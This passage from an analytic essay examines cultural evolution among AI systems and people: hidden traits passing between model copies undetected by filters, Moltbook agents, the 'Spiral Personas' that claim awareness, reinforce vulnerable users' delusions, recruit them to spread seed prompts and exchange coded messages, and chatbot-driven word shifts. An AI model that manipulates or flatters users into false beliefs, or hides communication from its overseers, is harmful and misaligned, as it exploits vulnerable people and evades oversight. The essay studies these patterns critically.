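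This happened because the two models started as copies of each other. Giving the first model a love of owls changed its internal settings slightly, and those changes affected everything it produced, including its numbers. Training the copy to produce the same numbers pushed its settings in the same direction. The effect mostly disappeared when the two models had different origins. A hidden trait could therefore pass from one of a company's models to the next, undetected by a filter that looks for the trait's content, but it could not easily spread to a rival's models.

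Groups of models can also form shared habits. Ariel Flint Ashery, Luca Maria Aiello and Andrea Baronchelli (2025) put language models into groups of between 24 and 200. In each round, two models each picked a name from a list, scoring points if they chose the same one and losing points if they did not. Each model remembered only its own last few rounds, yet whole groups settled on one name. Some names won far more often than expected by chance, even when individual models showed no preference at the start. A minority that kept choosing a different name could change the group's choice.

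No person chose the winning name, so this is culture among machines, though a minimal form of it. But the researchers had told the models to seek agreement and rewarded them for it, and the choice of name had no consequences. The most important result for AI risk is the group preference that no individual model had, because a company that tests one model at a time would not find it.

Models left to run for longer tend to repeat themselves. *A Multi-Timescale Recursive Self-Improvement Engine for Open-Ended Persona Growth* (2026) had eight models each run a fictional character's life for 40 days, at five events a day. By a five-day measure, 95% to 98% of actions repeated earlier kinds, and every model had passed 90% by day 11. In *When LLMs Modify Themselves* (2026), Google's Gemini repeatedly rewrote itself in a mode aimed at happiness. It first called itself the Weaver, but dropped that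 name because a tapestry is dead and does not grow. It then became the Gardener, but rejected that for having too much to manage, and within four or five rounds the earlier names began to come back. Both tests used one model at a time and a particular set-up, so a varied group might repeat itself less. Even so, this looks like the kind of repetition that would count against a self-sustaining machine culture.

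### Networks of agents

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026, seemed to offer the best chance to watch such a culture form. Agents posted about their consciousness and appeared to found a religion. *Your Outie Is a Wonderful Astronomer* (2026) summarises an early study that counted 44,411 posts in 12,209 sub-communities and found reputation systems, some toxic talk and extremely unequal participation.

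People could tell their agents what to post on Moltbook, or post themselves while pretending to be agents. The security firm Wiz found that about 17,000 people owned the 1.5 million registered agents, and that the site had no way to check whether an agent was an AI. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Ning Li (2026) used the timing of posts to distinguish autonomous activity from human involvement. The software behind the agents activates them at regular intervals, so irregular posting suggests that a person has intervened. Li could not trace any of the episodes that made Moltbook famous to a clearly autonomous agent.

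An agent that posts at regular intervals may still be following a character description that its owner wrote, so timing alone cannot show how much a person shaped its posts. Simulations avoid this problem. *Scientists Created an Entire Social Network Where Every User Is a Bot* (Tangermann, 2025) describes a simulation by Petter Törnberg and Maik Larooij, who filled an artificial network with chatbots running on GPT-4o. A tiny minority of posts drew most of the attention. None of the six remedies the researchers tried worked well. A chronological feed spread attention more evenly but brought extreme content to the top.

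Unequal attention therefore seems to arise among machines without human meddling. There is much weaker evidence that the religion and the hostility to people, which alarmed readers most, arose the same way. Even the habits that arise without meddling may be copies of human ones, since the models learned from human social media.

### Spiral Personas

The most complete claimed case of culture carried by both people and machines is a family of chatbot characters that Adele Lopez named Spiral Personas in *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025). These characters claim to be aware, keep talking about spirals and recursion, and get users to help create more characters like them. Lopez wanted to learn what chatbots were doing with users who had lost touch with reality, and searched by hand through hundreds, perhaps thousands, of accounts, mostly on Reddit.

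The pattern barely existed before January 2025 and increased sharply at the start of April. The great majority of cases started with GPT-4o, which had been out since May 2024, so Lopez suspects that an update on 27 March caused the increase. A later update that let ChatGPT remember past chats may have contributed. The main risk factors seemed to be heavy use of cannabis or psychedelics, mental illness or brain injury, and an interest in mysticism.

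| 2025 | Typical stage |
|---|---|
| April | A user reports that an AI has "awakened" |
| May | The user introduces it online, and they post as a pair, which they call a dyad |
| June | The pair starts a project, such as a manifesto, a community or a campaign for AI rights |
| July | The AI writes nearly everything the account posts, and personas converse through their users' accounts |
| August | Many users return to their old interests, some after catching the AI in a blatant lie |

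Lopez says that the timing of the stages varies considerably and that their order is partly a narrative device. This is a candidate for cultural evolution because of the projects. Some pairs spread *seeds*, short prompts meant to bring out a similar persona in someone else's chatbot. Others made *spores*, descriptions of one persona that let a user restore it later or move it to another company's model. A few exchanges between personas were in code that their users probably could not read. Lopez decoded one and found, among other things, a commitment to non-violence.

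In CivAI's *Parasitic AI*, a March 2026 update, Lopez estimated that about 30% of cases led to a project. The total may have reached about 10,000 at one point in 2025, according to TechRepublic's *What Is Spiralism?* (2026), though that number is uncertain.

Public posts are a skewed source because they leave out people who never tell anyone about their conversations with a persona, whether those conversations help or harm them. The posts also rarely include the whole conversation, so readers usually cannot tell whether the user or the chatbot first brought up spirals. Private chat logs would show this, and Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) used such logs in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*.

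### One source or many infections

When thousands of people post about the same odd symbols, the symbols may have spread from user to user, or each user could have got them separately from the same model. If GPT-4o tended to adopt this character whenever someone talked to it at length about its inner life, similar cases would appear among many users without any of them influencing another.

A simple model with invented numbers shows how to tell these apart. Suppose GPT-4o starts some new cases unprompted each month, and each case from the previous month leads to some more through seeds and posts.

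| | Mostly one source | Mostly contagion |
|---|---|---|
| Cases GPT-4o starts each month | 900 | 100 |
| New cases per existing case | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| New cases a month while GPT-4o is available | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| One month after it has gone | 100 | 900 |
| Three months after | 1 | 729 |

While the model is available, nobody could distinguish the two kinds of outbreak by counting cases. After the model is retired, the first kind collapses and the second dwindles slowly. Posts about Spiralism dropped sharply after GPT-4o's retirement in February 2026, according to TechRepublic's report on an investigation by The Verge. This looks more like the first kind, but the evidence is not conclusive, because the retirement also removed the model that sustained the personas most easily, which would have slowed contagion too.

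Other facts favour a common source. If 30% of cases lead to a project, each project has to produce more than three new cases for the personas to keep going by contagion alone. Yet *A Religion With No Church* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that many of the accounts drew little or no response, and that some seemed to be writing for future training data more than for people. Lopez says the behaviour usually appeared without a seed. Lopez also produced something like it in Google's small model Gemma 3 4B, which cannot have learned it from the Spiral posts because its training data end in August 2024, before the posts existed.

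This makes spirals look like an attractor shared by several models, in the sense used for stories that drift towards the same form. *On Lopez's "The Rise of Parasitic AI"* (2026) points out that models from different companies learn from nearly the same text, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent sources. The problem gets worse with time because any model trained after April 2025 may have seen the Spiral posts. The essay proposes training two otherwise identical models, one with this material and one without, and asking both neutral questions about the gaps between conversations. That would be expensive, but it would separate what models learn from the posts from what they would produce anyway.

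Contagion played some part. When Lopez tried a few of the seeds on GPT-5, they worked about half the time, and users moved their personas to Gemini, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek. Before the retirement, Fortune (2026) reported that people were trying to keep GPT-4o running on their own computers through OpenAI's interface for programmers. One Reddit user joked that "we are being used as copy and paste bots", and all of these steps did need a determined person.

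### Parasites or misguided kindness

Lopez calls most of these personas parasites because they reinforce their users' false beliefs while getting the users to spread them. A commenter on the essay offers a less sinister explanation. The personas claim to be conscious beings in distress, and people who believe that will naturally post on their behalf, learn their peculiar language and neglect old hobbies, for the same reasons that people give up their weekends to help refugees. The commenter compares Lopez's account to a study of Christianity that counts churches and occurrences of the word "Christ" without mentioning what Christians believe.

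Lopez replies that the users' motives don't affect whether the persona is a parasite. An ant infected with a fungus that makes it climb might feel happy and want to share the feeling, but the fungus would still be killing it. Lopez also thinks kindness is only part of the motive, because the personas tell users they are special for being early to a new era.

Both can be right about the part they describe. Sympathy explains why people pass the personas on, and people can do so even if they are being harmed. But the commenter's explanation is more useful for prediction because it implies that people will stop passing them on if they stop believing. In CivAI's article, for example, a user who had believed for six months gave up after a newer Claude model challenged ChatGPT's responses.

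The stronger reason to doubt the word "parasite" is that a cultural parasite, in Boudry and Hofhuis's sense, has features that exist because they helped it spread, and the personas' features may have another origin. If GPT-4o and Gemma produce talk of spirals and awakening with no seed and no history of copying, the spread of earlier personas cannot explain those features. GPT-4o's training is a likelier explanation, since it rewarded answers that users liked. The seeds are better candidates for parasites because users tested and revised them, but people did much of that selection on purpose. The personas may still be harmful, just as heroin is harmful without being a parasite in this sense.

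### The predictions for late 2026

*Persona Parasitology* draws testable predictions from the comparison with parasites. It argues that the replicator is a pattern of information and that the persona is only a symptom of it. A persona could therefore be sincerely kind while the pattern behind it spreads at its users' expense. The virulence trade-off implies that harming the user hinders this spread more on some routes than others, so the pattern should split into strains. A strain that depends on a long private friendship has to keep its user functioning, while one that only needs a manifesto to reach the web does not.

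The first of the essay's four predictions was to be checked in late 2026. The most recent accounts, from March to September 2026, allow a rough comparison with all four.

| Prediction | What observers have reported |
|---|---|
| Distinct strains appear, each suited to one route, such as private friendship, Reddit or training data | The same themes, and pairs that mix several routes |
| Useful traits, such as seeking continuity and AI rights, stay stable while symbols change | The useful traits persist, but so do the spirals |
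| Personas become subtler within months of any attempt to suppress them | A sharp fall in posts, with no clear wave of disguised successors |
| Harm splits into mild and severe cases, with few in between | No reliable measurements |

The first prediction has failed. According to the essay, a phenomenon that still looked uniform by now would be evidence against strong selection, and personas using several routes at once would count against the whole approach. Both seem to be the case. The essay also included the caveat that strains might take longer to appear if the numbers stayed small. The numbers did stay small, so the failure is not decisive.

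The second result is the most informative. The parasite view and the common-source view both predict that requests for memory and rights will last, because any chatbot character that claims to be a person would plausibly want them. The two views differ on the spirals, which should drift if they are only decoration and keep coming back if the models tend to produce them. The spirals kept coming back. The essay allows that they might turn out to be useful for spreading, but this makes its prediction compatible with either outcome and therefore a weak test.

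The third is hard to score. Coded messages and transfers to other models date from 2025, before companies had done much to stop the personas. OpenAI has since retired GPT-4o and, in May 2026, changed ChatGPT so that it keeps track of warning signs over time. A persona that had adapted well to such measures would be hard to spot, so finding none proves little. But if the pattern were adapting quickly, at least a few clumsy attempts should have come to light, and the reported trend is downwards. About half of the accounts that Lopez first recorded were still active in August 2026, so some existing users have stayed loyal even as the number of posts has fallen.

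Public evidence could make the fourth prediction look correct even if it is wrong. Contented users post about their chatbots and newspapers report disasters, but neither source covers somebody who sleeps badly and sees a little less of their friends. Harm would therefore look split between mild and severe even if most cases were moderate. To test the prediction, researchers would need to sample users who have never posted about their chatbots.

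The essay lists several ways its comparison might fail. Ideas can recombine freely, AI systems can plan, and companies can replace the models that personas run on. The last has mattered most so far, because OpenAI could switch off the model that started most of the cases. A downloadable model with the same tendencies would give the personas far more time to evolve, and would be a much better test of whether they can.

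## How fast culture can change

Most of the rise and fall of the spiral personas took place within about a year, whereas small families have been spreading for two centuries. The claim that AI will make culture change too fast for people's defences to keep up combines three speeds: how often hosts copy a variant, how quickly the variant displaces its rivals, and how quickly people learn to resist it. AI could raise one without the others. For example, if people forwarded every joke twice as often, no joke would gain on any other.

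### From 1% of hosts to 99%

Displacement is easiest to calculate with odds. A variant held by 1% of hosts has odds of 1 to 99, and one held by 99% has odds of 99 to 1. Getting from the first to the second multiplies the odds by 99 × 99, or 9,801. The natural logarithm of 9,801 is about 9.2, so a variant that gains r in log-odds each round needs this many rounds:

9.2 / r

If r is 0.05, the variant gains about 5% more new hosts per existing host than its rivals do, and it needs about 184 rounds.

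| One round of copying every | Time from 1% to 99% |
|---|---|
| 25-year generation | 4,600 years |
| Year | 184 years |
| Month | 15 years |
| Day | Six months |

Doubling the advantage would halve each of these times, just as doubling the pace of copying would.

The table assumes that each round gives people a real chance to switch, but their attention is limited. If a chatbot mentions an idea to a woman every day but she reconsiders her view of it only once a year, she goes through one round a year. Competing variants also keep appearing, and faster copying means that a variant is replaced sooner as well as succeeding sooner. After 100 rounds the variant in the table would have about 60% of hosts, and if people then found another they liked better, the first variant would never reach 99%.

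The table also leaves out resistance. Suppose people take five years to recognise that the variant is harmful. With monthly copying, it will have reached about 17% of hosts by then. With daily copying, it reaches 17% in two months, so people would have to respond thirty times as fast to stop it at the same point.

### How fast culture has changed so far

*The Pace of Cultural Evolution* (Perreault, 2012) compares 573 rates of change in features of artefacts, such as the length of arrowheads and the thickness of pots, with 503 rates of change in animals' bodies.

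| Interval | Typical change in animals | Typical change in artefacts |
|---|---|---|
| About a month | 1% | 1% |
| One year | 1.4% | 2.2% |
| 1,000 years | 6% | 42% |

Artefacts changed faster, but both changed far less over long periods than their yearly rates would suggest. An arrowhead that grew by 2.2% a year for 1,000 years would end up billions of times its original length. But many changes reverse, and others stop when an object reaches the limits of what works, so a few years of rapid change are a poor basis for predicting the next century.

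Lambert, Leroi and colleagues seemed to find something different in 2020. Scientific American's *Pop Culture’s Rate of Change May Mirror Organic Evolution* reports that they tracked traits such as loud guitars in 17,094 American hit songs from 1960 to 2010, along with traits of cars, nineteenth-century novels and British Medical Journal articles. All four changed at about the same pace as four animal populations, including Darwin's finches. Leroi's explanation is that the songs change but the music stays much the same. For example, guitar rock goes out of fashion, then sounds fresh again a few years later and returns to the charts.

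The two results conflict less than they seem to. Lambert's team used animals that biologists had studied hoping to see evolution within decades, and these probably evolve at close to the fastest rates in nature. Perreault's sample included many animals that evolve more slowly. Culture can therefore change faster than most animals evolve, but only about as fast as the quickest of them. The methods also differ, since Perreault measured the sizes of objects and Lambert's team followed many traits at once.

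Neither study covers the norms and values that matter most to the argument about AI, and Perreault says it is unclear how far the findings extend to them. Perreault also thinks archaeologists miss some of the fastest changes, because they can mistake a sudden new style for the arrival of a new population.

AI could still push these rates up. Bentley, Lipo and colleagues (2007), in *Regular rates of popular culture change reflect random copying*, found that entries on lists of the most popular music, first names and dog breeds in the United States were replaced at a steady rate. In their model, this rate depends on the length of the list and on how many new variants people introduce, but not on the size of the population. If the same is true of AI, adding millions of AI systems to the population would not by itself make fashions change faster, but a large increase in new variants from those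 systems would. Culture could also change faster than it has in the past. *Game-Changing Innovations* presents a model in which culture alters the conditions of its own evolution, which can produce abrupt shifts as well as gradual change.

### Words that chatbots favour

The most precisely dated evidence that AI is changing human culture comes from vocabulary. In journals from the publisher MDPI, the share of articles containing "underscore" or a related word rose from 0.8% in 2021 to 22.8% in 2025, according to *Have LLM-associated terms increased in article full texts in all fields?* (2026).

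The change extends beyond science and English. For *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages*, Juzek (2026) gave a version of GPT-4.1 the first halves of news sentences from before ChatGPT, had it complete them, and listed the words it used much more often than the journalists had. Between 2020–21 and 2023–24, the top 20 words in each language became 15.1% more common in the news on average. Comparison words, which the model and the journalists had used equally often, became 4.5% less common. But in eight of the 34 languages, the AI-favoured words became less common.

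Because chatbots may have written many of these sentences, unscripted speech is better evidence of a change in people's own language. Anderson, Galpin and Juzek (2025), in *Model Misalignment and Language Change*, compared 22.1 million words from science and technology podcasts recorded before and after 2022. AI-favoured words became about 23% more common, while their synonyms rose by about 3%, an increase that could be due to chance. But many of the AI-favoured words were already becoming more common before 2022, so chatbots may have amplified a trend that people started.

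*Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) is a much larger study that deals with this problem better. Its data now extend to April 2026 and cover 824,634 podcast episodes that a classifier judged to be unscripted. For each AI-favoured word, it estimates how often people would have used the word without ChatGPT, based on a combination of other words whose use had followed the same path before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. In science and technology podcasts, the use of "delve" was about 44% above this estimate 13 to 18 months after the release. The increase was about 30% in education and business podcasts, and sports podcasts showed none.

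Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favoured most, 28 became more common after its release, 13 of them clearly so. Yakura and colleagues repeated the analysis for 28 earlier dates, treating each as ChatGPT's release date, and found no such rise.

They also ran an experiment in which 496 people played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After three minutes of unrelated tasks, people described new pictures aloud. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the other word 23% of the time. Only 15 people had noticed anything about the chatbot's vocabulary. This shows that talking to a chatbot can change someone's word choices, though the experiment only tested this over a few minutes.

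By a rough estimate from the log-odds formula, "delve" would have taken about 33 years to go from 1% to 99% of science and technology podcast episodes if it had kept rising at its initial rate. At the rate "underscore" rose in MDPI articles, the same change would take about ten years. Machines probably account for much of the difference, because they can put a word into an article without changing anyone's vocabulary. "Underscore" became less common in unscripted science and technology podcasts after ChatGPT's release.

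### Whether vocabulary says anything about values

Values should usually change more slowly than words, because a value is connected to a person's other beliefs, friendships and habits, whereas anyone can start saying "delve" without committing to anything. *Technohybridism* (Liapis and Panagopoulos, 2026) distinguishes several levels at which AI might change language, from single words to standard phrases, ways of framing an issue and, at the deepest level, the concepts people reason with. Changes at the deeper levels matter more but are harder to detect. At every level, researchers need an estimate of what would have happened without AI.

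Scientific papers are a useful test because researchers can measure their topics as well as their words. Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, analysed 2.5 million papers from 2015 to 2025. Of 14,484 common English words, 1,066 showed a change in their usage trend after 2022, mostly upwards. That is 7% of common vocabulary, which is a noticeable change. Bekkerman and colleagues call it negligible beside the tens of millions of distinct words in the papers, but most of those cannot be everyday words.

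The papers' contents changed much less. Topics remained as varied as before in physics and mathematics. They became less varied in computer science, but that trend began years before ChatGPT. Health and life sciences seemed to show a sharp loss of variety after 2022, but most of it disappeared when the researchers removed 105 standard phrases about matters such as licensing and authors' roles. So wording can change a lot with little change in what people study, at least over three years.

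A single conversation can shift people's values quickly, but the shift may not last. In *Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026), 200 Americans wrote advice for people facing real dilemmas. Some first discussed the dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes, and the rest read a fixed text written by AI. The chatbots had instructions not to recommend a decision or promote any value. The people who talked to them still gave more weight to personal aims such as success, relative to duties to others, than those who read the text. The difference had shrunk to almost nothing by the next task, which everyone did without a chatbot.

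A chatbot that argues for a moral theory can have a longer effect. Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, had 124 people discuss 20 dilemmas with a chatbot that argued either for following fixed moral rules or for doing whatever produced the best overall outcome. Each group moved towards its chatbot's theory, and most of the effect remained two weeks later. However, the follow-up used the same 20 dilemmas, so some people may have remembered their answers rather than changed how they would judge a new case.

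Both experiments were small, and they used different measures. They suggest that lasting changes in values need more than incidental exposure, but neither tested the hundreds of conversations that many people will have with chatbots over several years. The spread of "delve" is therefore good evidence that machines can influence people without their noticing, but we can infer little from it about how fast values will change.

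### How quickly people learn to resist

Smoking shows how slowly a culture can defend itself against a harmful habit. Cigarettes became popular with American men around the First World War, but because lung cancer takes decades to develop, smoking spread for a generation before studies firmly linked it to the disease in 1950. In 1965, a year after the US Surgeon General's warning, about 42% of American adults still smoked, and it took another forty years for that share to halve. Addiction and the tobacco industry's campaigns also slowed the response.

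A defence can come much faster, as it did against spam. By 2003, about half of all email was spam, and within a few years filters were keeping most of it out of people's inboxes. A program checked each message as it arrived, so people did not have to learn to resist each new one. But the filters learned from messages that users had marked as spam, which users could do because they recognised spam at a glance. A filter could not have learned this way to block cigarette advertisements in 1920, because smokers did not yet connect smoking with lung cancer.

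The reaction against AI-favoured words was also fast once it began. Researchers pointed out several of these words in March and April 2024, about sixteen months after ChatGPT's release. Geng and Trotta (2025) found in *Human-LLM Coevolution* that words such as "delve" and "intricate" began to decline almost immediately in the abstracts of scientific preprints. In podcasts, "delve" peaked around the middle of 2024. In the six months to April 2026, it was about 15% below its expected level in science and technology podcasts and 30% below in business podcasts.

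People's awareness may not have caused the fall. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, and later models used "delve" much less. Geng and Trotta think the decline in abstracts began too early for this change to be the main cause, but it could explain part of what followed. In *LLM Detection as an Intervention*, Jagadeesan, Hashimoto and Kleinberg (2026) studied the words whose use changed most in computer science abstracts. Far more style words rose and then fell between 2022 and 2025 than in any of eight earlier three-year periods. Ordinary fashion is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the result does not show how much of the fall came from writers' choices and how much from changes to the models.

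This defence was also narrow. While "delve" declined, "significant", another word that ChatGPT favours, kept rising, probably because it is too common to make anyone suspicious. Authors had a reason to hide signs that a chatbot had written their work, but they could keep using the chatbot and remove only its best-known words. "Boast" and "meticulous" have also stayed above their expected levels in podcasts. People would be less likely to notice a harmful value expressed in ordinary language, just as they are less likely to notice "significant" than "delve".

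### Whether AI speeds up defences too

AI can help people notice a change. A speech-recognition program transcribed the 737,083 hours of podcasts in Yakura and colleagues' study, taking about two minutes for each hour. One person would need 84 years to listen to them without a break. AI can also help with correction, as in the conversations that reduced belief in new conspiracy theories. But AI is less reliable at judging single texts. Geng and Trotta found that a leading detector gave abstracts fully revised by a model almost the same scores as the originals. Simple word counts across thousands of abstracts showed the change much more clearly.

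Of the delays in responding to a harmful practice, AI can do least to shorten the wait for harm to appear. Suppose a harmful practice begins with 1% of hosts and an r of 0.05. Its damage takes five years to show, researchers need ten more years to prove it, and people need another ten to respond. With one round of copying a year, the practice would reach only about 3% of hosts in those 25 years.

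Suppose AI cuts the research to one year and the response to two, but also speeds up copying to once a month. The defence now takes eight years instead of 25, yet the practice still reaches 55% of hosts. Even if people responded the moment the damage appeared, the practice would already have reached 17%. These numbers are invented, but they show how defences can become much faster and still fall behind.

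The claim that defences lag holds for harms that take years to appear, but not for visible problems that are easy to fix, such as the sycophantic GPT-4o update. For slow harms, early warning signs could help more than faster persuasion. For example, if the harm from a diet normally took five years to notice, a blood test that showed kidney damage after six months would remove most of that wait.

### The slowest step

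When an idea has to change what people value, that change is the slowest step. Machines can already copy a text in seconds, so making them faster would hardly matter. Rahman and colleagues note that a person's overall ranking of values usually changes over years, though particular values can become more prominent for a few minutes. Children who learn from machines could adopt new values without giving up old ones, but a new generation takes about 25 years to grow up. Even if the odds of holding some value rose tenfold with each generation, the value would take four generations, or a century, to spread from 1% of people to 99%. A much faster change would require adults to change their values too.

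This makes the premise about speed more convincing for words, rumours and fashions than for values. It also gives people some protection, but only against ideas that need to persuade them. If AI agents copied from one another a harmful way of setting rents or screening job applicants, it could replace other methods within days without changing anyone's values. The slowest step would then be waiting for the harm to tenants or applicants to become visible. Trying the method in a few places first would let people see the harm before every agent had adopted it.
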